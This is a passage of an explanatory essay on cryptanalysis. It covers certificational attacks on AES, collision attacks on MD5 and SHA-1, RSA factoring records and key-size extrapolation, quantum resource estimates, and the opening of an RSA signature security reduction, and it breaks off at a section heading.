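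An attack is called certificational if it beats the generic attack on paper but nobody could carry it out. Biryukov, Dunkelman and colleagues (2009) observed in *Key Recovery Attacks of Practical Complexity on AES Variants* that most cryptanalytic papers discuss such attacks. They gave the example of an attack on the cipher SHACAL-1 that takes 2^423 encryptions, which counts as an attack because SHACAL-1 accepts keys of up to 512 bits.

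Bitcoin mining gives a sense of the practical limit, because miners compete to compute SHA-256 hashes on special-purpose chips. By Aumasson's figures, they computed about 2^74 hashes every ten minutes at the start of 2020, roughly 30 times the 10^18 trials a second assumed earlier. At that rate, 2^80 operations would take 11 hours, 2^100 about 1,300 years and 2^128 about 340 billion years.

Aumasson overstates the safety of 2^100 by giving a time in years that should be in seconds. He imagines ten billion processors, each testing ten billion keys a second, and says they would need more than twelve thousand years for a one-in-a-million chance of success. They would actually need more than twelve thousand seconds, or about three and a half hours. The full 2^100 operations would take about 400 years. The miners had already reached a third of that speed, so 2^100 clearly belongs in the "wounded"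 category.

The grades mostly concern time, so a judge has to check the number of targets and the access the attack assumes separately. If a million people have encrypted the same known block, an attacker who will accept any one of their keys needs only a millionth of the work. The access an attack assumes can matter more than the amount of work. It also helps to know whether anyone has run the attack, since published estimates are sometimes wrong. In a comment under Schneier's *New Attack on AES* (2011), a reader recalls that researchers announced an attack on the hash function SHA-1 at about 2^52 and later withdrew it.

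### What physics rules out

The attacks in these papers can need far more storage than exists. Aumasson estimates that all the hard drives shipped in 2016 could hold about 2^72 bytes, while the 2013 attack on seven rounds of AES-128 needs 2^100 bytes, about 270 million times as much. Aumasson also calculates, from the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of how much information the universe could hold, that a volume the size of the Earth could hold at most about 2^201 bits.

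Computation requires a minimum amount of energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. If testing a key erased only one bit, testing 2^256 keys would take more energy than two trillion suns give off in their lifetimes. Testing 2^128 keys would take about 270 terawatt-hours, roughly Britain's annual electricity use. But a real test erases thousands of bits, and real chips use far more than the minimum energy for each one, so an exhaustive search for a 128-bit key is still hopeless.

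Performing 2^128 operations is out of reach because actual machines are too expensive and inefficient. Aumasson writes that physical limits make it permanently impossible, but energy limits alone rule out 2^256 operations, not 2^128. He argues more convincingly that comparing attacks that need more than 2^150 operations doesn't help anyone assess risk. He quotes John Kelsey of NIST, the US standards agency, who compared the step from 80 to 128 bits to the difference between a mission to Mars and one to Alpha Centauri, and saw no meaningful difference between 192 and 256 bits.

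### The biclique attack on AES-128

For its first decade as a standard, AES-128 had no published attack on all ten rounds that was faster than exhaustive search. In 2011, *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, by Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, presented one that takes 2^126.18 encryptions instead of 2^128. At 10^18 encryptions a second, the attack would take about 3 trillion years instead of 11 trillion.

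The attack tests every key, but shares work between similar ones:

1. The attacker divides the 2^128 keys into 2^112 groups of 65,536 and arranges each group in a grid of 256 rows and 256 columns.
2. For each group, the attacker constructs 256 ciphertexts and 256 internal states from three rounds before the end. The key in row *i* and column *j* turns state *j* into ciphertext *i*. Mathematicians call a network that joins every member of one set to every member of another a biclique. Moving along a row and moving down a column affect different S-boxes, so the attacker can work out the two effects separately and combine them. About 512 short computations cover the last three rounds for all 65,536 keys.
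3. The attacker has the victim decrypt the 256 ciphertexts. If the victim's key is in the group, it turns one of the resulting plaintexts into the matching state over the first seven rounds.
4. To test a key, the attacker computes forwards from the plaintext and backwards from the state, and checks whether the two results agree on one byte in the middle. Neighbouring keys share most of this computation, so the attacker stores it once and recomputes only what changes.

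A full AES-128 encryption, including preparing the round keys, uses 200 S-box lookups. The attack's last step recomputes 55 of these lookups for each key, which takes 0.275 of the work of an encryption. Testing all 2^128 keys this way takes as much work as 2^126.14 encryptions, and the other steps account for the rest of the attack's total.

The data requirement looks less practical than the running time. The attacker needs decryptions of up to 2^88 different ciphertexts, which would take the victim ten years at 10^18 blocks a second. Bogdanov and colleagues put the memory at only 2^8 stored computations, but that doesn't include the victim's answers. The attack makes 2^120 requests in all, so the attacker must either repeat requests or store 2^92 bytes of answers, a million times the hard-drive capacity shipped in 2016. Aumasson considers the attack to need more resources in practice than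 exhaustive search.

Later versions of the attack need almost no data, so the data requirement alone doesn't make it impractical. Bogdanov, Chang and colleagues (2014), in *Bicliques with Minimal Data and Time Complexity for AES (Extended Version)*, used a computer search to find a version that takes 2^126.67 encryptions and two known plaintexts. Gstir and Schläffer (2013), in *Fast Software Encryption Attacks on AES*, programmed another version, which needs 16 chosen plaintexts. On two Intel processors, it tested keys 13 and 17 per cent faster than ordinary exhaustive search.

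Gstir and Schläffer also tried a simpler method, changing one byte of the key at a time and reusing the parts of the encryption that stayed the same. In theory this saves 64 of the 200 lookups, but in practice it was 3 per cent faster on one processor and slower on the other. Every real cipher allows some version of this trick, because a changed key bit takes a round or two to affect everything else. Every cipher would therefore be broken if any saving over 2^128 counted as a break. For this reason, they wanted a way to separate clever exhaustive search from attacks on a cipher's structure that might improve, and they judged that the biclique attack was probably not a structural attack of that kind.

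The lookup count supports them. An attacker who tests every key and recomputes even one S-box for each still does the work of about 2^120 encryptions, which is 1/200 of exhaustive search. To do better, the attacker would have to find a way to discard keys without testing them, which would be a different attack.

### Related-key attacks on AES-192 and AES-256

In *Related-key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256*, Biryukov and Khovratovich (2009) broke all the rounds of the two AES versions with longer keys. Their attacks assume that the victim uses four keys related in ways the attacker has chosen.

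The designers' bound on trails in AES doesn't apply when the two keys differ, because the difference between the round keys can cancel the difference between the messages. AES-256 spreads a key change slowly from one round key to the next, so an attacker can arrange many cancellations. Biryukov and Khovratovich found a trail through the first half of the cipher whose probability depends on only five active S-boxes, and one through the second half that depends on three. Each of these S-boxes contributes a factor of 2^-6, so the trails have probabilities of 2^-30 and 2^-18.

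They joined the halves with a boomerang attack. The attacker encrypts two messages with a chosen difference under keys A and B, changes both ciphertexts in the same way, and decrypts the results under keys C and D. If everything goes as predicted, the two new messages again have the chosen difference. Each trail has to work twice, so the probability is 2^(-30-30-18-18), or 2^-96. Finding enough successes to recover the AES-256 key takes 2^99.5 time and data, and 2^77 memory.

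These figures still beat exhaustive search when memory is counted as well as time. Even with 2^77 processors in place of the memory, an exhaustive search for a 256-bit key would take 2^179 steps. The AES-192 attack is worse than exhaustive search by this measure, because it needs 2^176 time and 2^152 memory, and 2^152 processors could search all 192-bit keys in 2^40 steps.

So the case against the AES-256 attack rests on its assumption about keys. Some assumptions of this kind would let an attacker break any cipher. Suppose the attacker can have the same messages encrypted under both *k* + 1 and *k* ⊕ 1, where *k* is the secret key. If the last bit of *k* is 0, these are the same key and produce the same ciphertexts. If it is 1, the keys differ, and the ciphertexts almost certainly do too. Repeating the test with 2, 4, 8 and so on reveals the other bits.

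Daemen and Rijmen (2012), in *On the Related-Key Attacks Against AES*, used this example, then tried to define fairly what the AES-256 attacker may request. The attack requires relations between round keys, so the attacker has to run part of the key preparation, add a difference and run it backwards. They showed that an attacker who may request such keys could recover the key of any block cipher with about 500 queries. A rule could forbid those requests and still permit the four keys the AES-256 attack needs, but only if it were tailored to that attack. Daemen and Rijmen were defending their own design, and Biryukov and Khovratovich point out that resistance to related-key attacks was one of its stated goals. Even so, the argument shows that this attack reveals little about AES-256 in ordinary use.

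Related keys do occur in badly designed systems. WEP, the original encryption standard for Wi-Fi, made each packet's key by putting a public three-byte number in front of the same secret, and attackers exploited the relation between keys to recover the secret within minutes. Related keys also matter when a designer builds a hash function from a block cipher, because the message then serves as the key and the attacker can choose it. Microsoft's first Xbox checked its startup code with a hash function built this way from the cipher TEA. Every TEA key has three others that encrypt identically, which let hackers alter the code without changing its hash.

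Within months, the time needed for related-key attacks on shortened AES-256 fell to a practical level. Schneier reports in *Another New AES Attack* that an attack on nine rounds takes 2^39 time with two related keys, and one on ten rounds takes 2^45 time with a stronger kind of relation. The full cipher has 14 rounds. He saw no reason for existing users to switch, but advised new applications to use AES-128, because the flaw in how AES-256 prepares its round keys doesn't affect the shorter key. A year later, Rijmen (2010) published *Practical-Titled Attack on AES-128 Using Chosen-Text Relations*, whose entire abstract is "A new attack on AES-128." The cryptographer Jonathan Katz (2010) wrote in *A Fault Attack Construction Based On Rijmen's Chosen-Text Relations Attack* that he read it as a joke about unrealistic assumptions.

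### Do attacks only get better?

Schneier often repeats a saying that he heard came from the NSA: "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." The best-known examples are the attacks on the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1.

MD5 produces 128-bit fingerprints, so a generic collision search takes about 2^64 operations. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its main component, but he had to choose the starting value, which the standard fixes. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found collisions in MD5 itself in about an hour on a large IBM computer. A search now takes 30 seconds on a smartphone, according to Stevens, Karpman and colleagues.

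The two messages in these early collisions were mostly meaningless data. A chosen-prefix collision is more dangerous because the attacker can start with any two different beginnings and find endings that give both messages the same fingerprint. In 2008 researchers used one against a certificate authority, a company whose signatures web browsers rely on to confirm which key belongs to which site. They bought an ordinary website certificate and transferred its signature to a second certificate with the same MD5 fingerprint. The second certificate made them a certificate authority too, so they could have impersonated any secure website. In 2012 security companies discovered Flame, espionage software that had used another MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature and spread as a fake Windows update.

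SHA-1 produces 160-bit fingerprints, so a generic collision search takes 2^80 operations. In 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published an attack that needed 2^69, and Wang and others soon announced one that needed 2^63. Nobody produced a computed result on the full function until ten years later, when Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin (2015), in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, computed a collision from a starting value of their own choice in ten days on 64 graphics processors. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017), in *The first collision for full SHA-1*, then found a collision from the standard starting value. It took 2^63.1 operations, or about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-processor time. Aumasson notes that this was close to the 2005 estimate. The estimated number of operations hardly fell in those twelve years, but computing became cheaper and analysts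 worked out how to run the attack.

Leurent and Peyrin (2020) cut the cost again in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, reducing the work for an ordinary collision to 2^61.2, or about $11,000 in rented graphics processors. In 2012, Schneier had published an estimate that a collision would cost $2.77 million that year and about $43,000 by 2021. Leurent and Peyrin also computed the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1, using 900 graphics processors for two months. They used it to make two keys for the email encryption program PGP that belonged to different people but had matching fingerprints, so a signature vouching for one also vouched for the other.

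Leurent and Peyrin concluded that SHA-1 signatures offer "virtually no security in practice". Gutmann (2020) objected in *Recent improvements on SHA-1 attacks* that this is true only if the attacker has two months and tens of thousands of dollars to prepare a forgery. That time and expense protect a signature on something worth less than the attack, but not one that many valuable systems rely on.

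Other attacks have barely improved. Finding an input that produces a given MD5 fingerprint, known as a preimage attack, should take 2^128 operations, and Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki reduced this to about 2^123.4 in 2009. No preimage attack on MD5 is close to practical, and Aumasson expects that none ever will be. Preimages are harder to find than collisions because the attacker has to hit a fixed target and can't adjust both messages to control the differences between them. The biclique attack on AES-128 has improved by only about 0.2 bits, to 2^126.0 in 2015.

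### Whether to act on an attack that nobody can run

Schneier treats a certificational attack as a warning. After the biclique attack, he repeated his call for more rounds in AES. He told a reader that he expected no practical attack for a long time, "which is why the community should start thinking about migrating now". After another reader objected, he clarified that he meant only new systems, because a cipher is easiest to change before anyone has installed it. Replacing an algorithm can take many years. In 2020, 15 years after the first attack on SHA-1, the older branch of GnuPG, a PGP program, still used SHA-1 by default to certify identities.

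Aumasson calls this way of reading attacks "numerology", a term he takes from Ian Grigg and Peter Gutmann. An attacker who could carry out 2^90 operations would do better to buy an unpublished software flaw and read the victim's keys directly, whatever their length. Replacing a cipher also has risks. One reader of Schneier's post pointed out that when two computers support several versions of a standard, an attacker who controls the connection can often trick them into using the weakest.

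Organisations have sometimes acted on the warning. When researchers lowered the estimated security of an elliptic curve called BN256 from 128 bits to around 100, the internet company Cloudflare and the digital currency Zcash moved to another curve, though both acknowledged that there was no practical risk. Zcash's new curve also turned out to have less than 128 bits of security.

MD5 and SHA-1 are the usual evidence for Schneier's view, but they don't distinguish it from Aumasson's. The 2^69 attack of 2005 already broke SHA-1 on Aumasson's scale, so users following his rule would also have abandoned it. A better test is an attack that starts near or above 2^100 and later needs far less computation. The attacks on 13-round LEA and six-round ChaCha both did this, although the one on ChaCha still needs too much data to run. Both targets had many rounds removed, and no full standard cipher has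 been broken this way, but the examples show that a very large exponent can reflect a poor method of attack. The biclique attack is safe to ignore less because of its size than because it tests every key, which keeps it from improving much further. An attack without that limit deserves more attention, even at 2^127.

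## Setting key sizes from factoring and discrete-logarithm records

RSA and Diffie-Hellman, the two oldest public-key schemes still in wide use, each depend on one arithmetic operation that is easy to do and hard to undo. They have no rounds to remove, so analysts usually weaken them for study by using smaller numbers. Analysts break the largest key they can with the computing resources available, publish the amount of computation it took, and use that figure to estimate how much a full-sized key would require.

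Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA in 1977. An RSA public key contains a number *N*, the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can factor *N* into those primes can calculate the private key. A typical key today has 2048 bits, or 617 decimal digits.

Diffie-Hellman, published in 1976, lets two people agree on a secret key over a public line. They openly choose a prime *p* and a number *g*. One person picks a secret *a* and sends the remainder when *g*^*a* is divided by *p*, and the other does the same with a secret *b*. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret and divides by *p* again, which leaves both with the remainder of *g*^(*ab*) as the key. An eavesdropper who could work out *a* from the remainder of *g*^*a* would get the key too. Finding *a* is the discrete-logarithm problem. For example, 5^6 is 15,625, which leaves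 a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, so the discrete logarithm of 8 to base 5, modulo 23, is 6.

### The number field sieve

Trying every possible divisor of a 2048-bit number *N* takes up to 2^1024 steps. Better methods find two numbers *s* and *t* such that *N* divides *s*² − *t*². Since *s*² − *t*² = (*s* − *t*)(*s* + *t*), one prime factor of *N* often divides *s* − *t* and the other divides *s* + *t*. The greatest common divisor of *N* and *s* − *t*, which is quick to compute, is then a factor.

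Bernstein, in *The factorization of RSA-1024*, shows this with *N* = 611. Multiply 14, 64 and 75 each by the number 611 larger than itself:

- 14 × 625 = 2 × 5⁴ × 7
- 64 × 675 = 2⁶ × 3³ × 5²
- 75 × 686 = 2 × 3 × 5² × 7³

Every prime appears an even number of times in the product of all three lines, so the product is a square, 4,410,000². When divided by 611, 625 leaves the same remainder as 14, and the numbers in each of the other pairs also leave the same remainder as each other. The product therefore leaves the same remainder as (14 × 64 × 75)², or 67,200², so 611 divides the difference of the two squares. The greatest common divisor of 611 and 4,410,000 − 67,200 is 47, which gives the factorization 611 = 47 × 13.

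The number field sieve, the fastest known method for large keys, finds its squares in much the same way but works with smaller numbers, which are more likely to split into small primes. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) gives the computing time of each step for RSA-240, a 795-bit number, in core-years. A core-year is one processor core running for a year.

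1. **Polynomial selection.** The attacker looks for two polynomials that share a root modulo *N*, choosing a pair that will produce small numbers in the next step. This took 76 core-years.
2. **Sieving.** Each pair of small whole numbers gives one value from each polynomial. The attacker keeps the pairs for which both values split entirely into primes below a limit, in this case about 2^37. This took 794 core-years and produced 6 billion distinct relations.
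3. **Linear algebra.** The attacker finds a set of relations in which every prime appears an even number of times. After much trimming, this meant solving a system of 282 million equations, which took 83 core-years.
4. **Square root.** The attacker takes the square root of both sides and finds the factors as with 611. This takes hours.

A variant of the method computes discrete logarithms. Its linear algebra is harder because it uses whole exponents, while factoring only requires knowing whether they are odd or even. For a 795-bit prime, Boudot and colleagues spent 625 core-years on that step and 3,177 in all, 3.3 times as many as factoring RSA-240 took. Nearly all of this work depends only on the prime. Finding an individual logarithm afterwards took a few thousand core-hours, less than a core-year. If many servers share a prime, an attacker who does the large computation once can then break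 each connection with little extra work.

The cost of the number field sieve is roughly

L_N[1/3, 1.923] = exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

This grows more slowly than any exponential in the key's length but faster than any fixed power of it. The full formula multiplies the exponent by 1 + o(1), where o(1) is a term that shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, at a rate nobody knows precisely. Boudot and colleagues warn that this term can easily hide large speedups or slowdowns. The formula is more useful for comparing numbers of similar size. It predicts that RSA-250 is 2.7 times as hard to factor as RSA-240, and the measured ratio was 2.8.

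### From RSA-129 to RSA-896

In August 1977 *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit key. Rivest estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the key's factors, after about 600 volunteers had lent their computers for eight months. Stamm-Wilbrandt has since factored the same number on a six-core desktop in about three hours.

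The forecast was far off because it assumed a slow factoring algorithm. Its hardware assumption was generous, a machine that could multiply 125-digit numbers in a nanosecond. When the inventors formally published RSA in 1978, they included a formula for the number of operations needed by a faster method, developed by Richard Schroeppel. For 129 digits, it gives about 6 × 10^17 operations. The volunteers used about 5,000 MIPS-years (a MIPS-year is a year's work at a million instructions a second), or 1.6 × 10^17 instructions. The close match is partly luck, since an operation in the formula is not the same as an instruction, but the inventors had a far better estimate within months of the original forecast.

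The company RSA later published a list of numbers as a public challenge, with cash prizes for factoring them. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* reports that RSA ended the contest because it considered the strength of common algorithms well enough understood. Researchers still use the list. Some of the numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits.

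| Number | Factored | Bits | Reported work |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 1994 | 426 | 5,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-155 | 1999 | 512 | 8,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-768 | 2009 | 768 | under 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-240 | 2019 | 795 | 953 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 2020 | 829 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | September 2026 | 862 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | September 2026 | 896 | about 30 GPU-years |

Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 on graphics processors (GPUs). Sixteen days later, Weis published the factors of RSA-896, the current record at 896 bits, found with Anthropic's model Claude (*RSA-896*, 2026). Lu factored RSA-270 in November, according to the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026), but that number is 895 bits long, one bit shorter than the record.

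Anyone can check a factorization with one multiplication, but readers usually have to trust the team's report of how much computation it took. Lu first joked that he had used paper and pencil, and Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, guessed that Lu had tried primes at random. That would have been hopeless, since there are more than 10^127 primes with 130 digits.

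### Hardware, software and better algorithms

Changing the algorithm made the largest difference. The volunteers of 1994 used the quadratic sieve, the number field sieve's predecessor. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026) cites quadratic sieve runs on modern processors that took 1,791 core-hours for RSA-140 and 11,664 for RSA-150, so ten more digits required 6.5 times as many core-hours. For the number field sieve, the formula gives a factor of less than four. The quadratic sieve was first used to factor RSA-155 in 2026, on GPUs, 27 years after the number field sieve was.

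Since then the basic algorithm has stayed the same, and gains have come from better implementations and faster machines. The discrete-logarithm records show how much each contributed. The 768-bit record of 2016 needed about 4,000 core-years of sieving. The 795-bit problem is about 2.25 times as hard, so the same programs would have needed about 9,000. Boudot and colleagues estimated from tests that their own program would have needed 3,100 on the same type of processor as the 2016 record. On their newer processors, it took 2,400. Better programs and settings therefore reduced the sieving time by a factor of 2.9, and faster cores reduced it by a further factor of 1.3.

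The 2026 records owe more to hardware. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, told Hall that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250, or about 8,000 core-years. Lu used 13.5 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of about 600 cores. The existing programs ran on ordinary processors, and adapting them to GPUs was a large job. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) credits AI with that engineering work and estimates that it shortened the project by a factor of four to eight. Devin, Cognition's coding system, helped Lu get from the first prompt to the factors in about three weeks.

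### Extrapolating to full-sized keys

RSA-250 is a good starting point because the work needed to factor it is well documented. For its 829-bit modulus *N*, ln *N* is about 574 and ln ln *N* about 6.35. The cube root of ln *N* is 8.31, and ln ln *N* to the power 2/3 is 3.43. Multiplying these by 1.923 gives 54.8, and e^54.8 is about 2^79.1. The same calculation gives 2^86.8 for 1024 bits and 2^116.9 for 2048. If the o(1) term is ignored, factoring a 1024-bit modulus therefore takes 2^7.7, or about 200, times as much work as factoring RSA-250, and a 2048-bit modulus takes almost 2^38 times as much.

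At 2.1 billion cycles a second, 2,700 core-years is about 2^67 processor cycles. The table below shows that number multiplied by each of the ratios, along with the security level that NIST assigns to each key size.

| Key size | Core-years | Processor cycles | NIST security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 bits | 550,000 | 2^75 | 80 bits |
| 2048 bits | 6 × 10^14 | 2^105 | 112 bits |
| 3072 bits | 2 × 10^21 | 2^127 | 128 bits |

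The extrapolated figures are five to seven bits lower than NIST's for the two smaller keys. The real gap is wider, because testing one key of a cipher takes many cycles. But the calculation leaves out the growing demands of the linear algebra for memory and for data transfer between machines, which would narrow the gap. Because the formula contains an unknown term, a difference of a few bits means little.

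A wealthy attacker could afford to factor a 1024-bit key. By the formula, it is 79 times as hard to factor as RSA-260, which cost roughly $400,000 at market prices, so factoring it would cost about $32 million. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* gives a similar estimate of $30 million. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that DeepMind's agents found cheaper ways to factor such keys and to forge signatures made with them. The forgery is still awkward because it takes four billion requests, according to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, a Russian news report.

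By the same method, breaking a 2048-bit key would cost about $37 quadrillion, some 300 times the world's annual economic output, and would remain unaffordable even after a thousandfold improvement.

These figures assume well-chosen primes. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) reports that in 2012 researchers recovered the private keys of tens of thousands of network devices that had used too little randomness. In 2017 other researchers found that a faulty chip made even 2048-bit keys practical to factor.

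### How the forecasts turned out

Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul published the best-known forecast of key sizes in 2001. They assumed that DES, the US standard cipher with a 56-bit key, was adequate for commercial use in 1982, and calculated which key sizes would give equivalent protection in later years. They also assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months, that better methods would halve the computation needed for factoring every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets would double every ten years. Together, these assumptions add about 1.4 bits a year to the work an attacker can do. Their table recommended 1,028 bits for 2002 and 2,054 for 2023.

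The public records have risen less than half as fast. By the formula, RSA-896 is 2^17.9 times as hard to factor as RSA-155, a rise of about 0.7 bits a year over 27 years. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Lenstra and Verheul were planning for attackers with far more money than the people who set records. But the team that factored RSA-768 was also too pessimistic about RSA. It expected 1024-bit keys to become similarly vulnerable within a decade, according to ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition*, but ten years later the record was 795 bits.

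Numbers of a special form can be factored with a much faster variant of the number field sieve that doesn't work on RSA keys. Some headlines misleadingly counted these results as progress against RSA. In 2007 a team used about 100 years of computer time to factor a special-form number of 307 digits, almost as long as a 1024-bit key, and Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007) presented 1024-bit RSA as the next hurdle.

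### When a smooth record collapsed

Forecasts of this kind assume that nobody finds a fundamentally better algorithm, but somebody did for one group of number systems in which Diffie-Hellman also works. These are finite fields of small characteristic, such as those with 2^*n* or 3^*n* elements. Designers liked them because they suit computer hardware, and for years the discrete-logarithm records in them advanced gradually.

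In 2012 a Japanese team needed about 100 core-years to solve the discrete-logarithm problem in a 923-bit field of this type. In April 2013, Faruk Göloğlu, Robert Granger, Gary McGuire and Jens Zumbrägel solved it in a 6,120-bit field in about 750 core-hours. Two months later Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Antoine Joux and Emmanuel Thomé announced a quasi-polynomial method. Its running time for an *n*-bit field grows roughly like *n* to the power log *n*, far more slowly than that of the number field sieve.

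Joux and others had found a way to avoid most of the sieving. In a field with *q* elements, the polynomial *x*^*q* − *x* splits into simple factors, one for each element. The attacker can use this identity to produce relations in which one side is already factored, instead of searching for them. The fields in the new records had the structure this method needs, but so did some fields that people had proposed for real systems. In 2014 Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Zumbrägel estimated that one elliptic curve with a claimed security level of 128 bits offered only 59 bits, because an attacker could move the problem from the curve into such a field.

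Fields modulo a large prime have no comparable identity, and nobody has extended the method to them or to factoring. But before 2013, an analyst could not have predicted the method from the record sizes alone.

Most elliptic-curve systems use curves on which this transfer doesn't help. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them, and the attacker must find how many times someone added a point to itself. On a well-chosen *n*-bit curve, the best known method is the generic attack, which takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps. A 256-bit curve therefore provides about 128 bits of security, which requires a 3072-bit modulus in RSA.

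The company Certicom set a series of elliptic-curve challenges in 1997. Chris Monico and a large group of volunteers solved a 109-bit challenge in 2002, and another team solved a 112-bit problem on 200 game consoles in 2009. By 2016 the record had reached about 117 bits. Solving a problem eight bits longer takes only about 16 times as much work, and faster hardware easily explains that increase over 14 years.

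In November 2026 many people suspected that factoring, too, was no longer a hard problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that AI laboratories were withholding major results that affected cryptography. According to America 2.0, he clarified two days later that the result he had specific information about was theoretical and did not imminently threaten systems in use. Germany's cybersecurity agency was also reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048. *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) found no public evidence for that claim.

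The published results gave a proven limit on the cost of factoring, but not a faster method. The number field sieve's cost formula rests on assumptions that work in practice but that nobody had proved. A Google AI system called Cogentic found an algorithm with a proven cost of the same form. 杨 (2026) points out in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, a Chinese news report, that its constant is as high as 105, compared with 1.92 for the number field sieve. Putting 105 into the formula for a 2048-bit key gives about 2^6400 steps, far more than trying every divisor would take. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, said the papers did not affect recommended key lengths, according to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026).

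*Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) similarly improved the best proven bound on the time needed to factor a number *N* without random choices. The bound had been about *N*^(1/5), or 2^410 for a 2048-bit key, and is now smaller than any fixed power of *N* once *N* is large enough. The number field sieve already achieves such a running time in practice.

### Quantum estimates without a quantum record

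In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms, including those on elliptic curves, in polynomial time. The largest number that *Is RSA broken?* lists as factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware is 21. No series of records shows how close anyone is to running the algorithm at a useful size, so analysts design the whole computation on paper and estimate the machine it would need.

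Those estimates have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced this to under a million qubits running for less than a week, as Google describes in *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*. Much of the reduction in qubits came from accepting a longer run. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million for a week is 168 million, but the smaller machine is still a more realistic engineering target.

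In 2026 another group reduced the estimate to 100,000 qubits. Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, had urged them to reword a draft, because journalists would think the group had already broken a key.

Physical qubits make frequent errors, so designers combine many of them into one reliable logical qubit. They also count Toffoli gates, a basic operation that takes relatively many resources. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes a design, developed with the help of a language model, that needs about 2,400 logical qubits and just under a billion of these gates. A version with about 2,200 logical qubits needs 1.13 billion gates.

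All of these figures depend on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built at that scale. But they give more warning than the largest number factored by a quantum computer, which could stay near 21 until the machines can correct their own errors and then rise abruptly. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson recalls asking whether such estimates might become too dangerous to publish, and says the security experts he most respects told him to publish them. Without waiting for a large factoring demonstration, NIST plans to deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, at every key size.

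## What a security proof establishes and what it assumes

The factoring records measure how hard it is to break RSA by factoring the modulus. But real systems combine the RSA operation with hashing and padding, and a mistake there can let an attacker forge signatures or read messages without factoring the modulus. Cryptographers try to rule this out with a reduction, a proof that anyone who breaks the whole scheme could also solve a specific problem believed to be hard. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, so the reduction relies on a hardness assumption.

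### A reduction for RSA signatures

An RSA public key contains the modulus *N* and a small exponent *e*, often 65,537. Anyone can raise a number to the power *e* and take the remainder modulo *N*. Reversing this means finding an *e*-th root modulo *N*, which is easy with the private key. Doing it without that key is the RSA problem: given a random *y*, find the *x* for which *x*^*e* leaves the remainder *y*. Factoring *N* solves the problem, and nobody knows whether there is an easier way.

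The simplest signature would be the *e*-th root of the message itself, but an attacker can easily forge one by picking any number *σ* and presenting *σ*^*e* as the message. The message will be gibberish, but *σ* is a valid signature for it. In full-domain hash, a scheme by Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, the signer hashes the message to a number between 0 and *N* − 1 and then takes the *e*-th root of the hash. The verifier raises the signature to the power *e* and compares the result with the hash of the message.

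The proof treats the hash function as a random oracle. In this model, the hash of each message is a random number that everyone must get by querying an oracle. Real hash functions are public programs, but in the model the reduction can simulate the oracle and choose its answers.

Suppose a program can forge signatures. It asks for the hashes of *q* messages and for signatures on some of them, then forges a signature on another. To keep the argument short, assume that it always asks for a message's hash before doing anything else with that message. Someone who wants the *e*-th root of *y* can use the forger like this:

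1. Pick a random number *j* from 1 to *q*, as a guess that the forgery will be on the *j*-th message.
2. When the forger asks for the hash of any other message, choose a random *r* and answer *r*^*e*. The answer looks random, and its root is *r*.
3. When the forger asks for the *j*-th hash, answer *y*.
4. When the forger asks for a signature, hand over the matching *r*. If it asks for a signature on the *j*-th message, the guess was wrong, so start again.
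5. If the forgery is on the *j*-th message, the forged signature is the *e*-th root of *y*.

This procedure doesn't use the private key. All the hashes are uniformly random and all the signatures are valid, so the forger can't distinguish the procedure from a real signer and succeeds as often as it would in a real attack.

### How much security the proof loses

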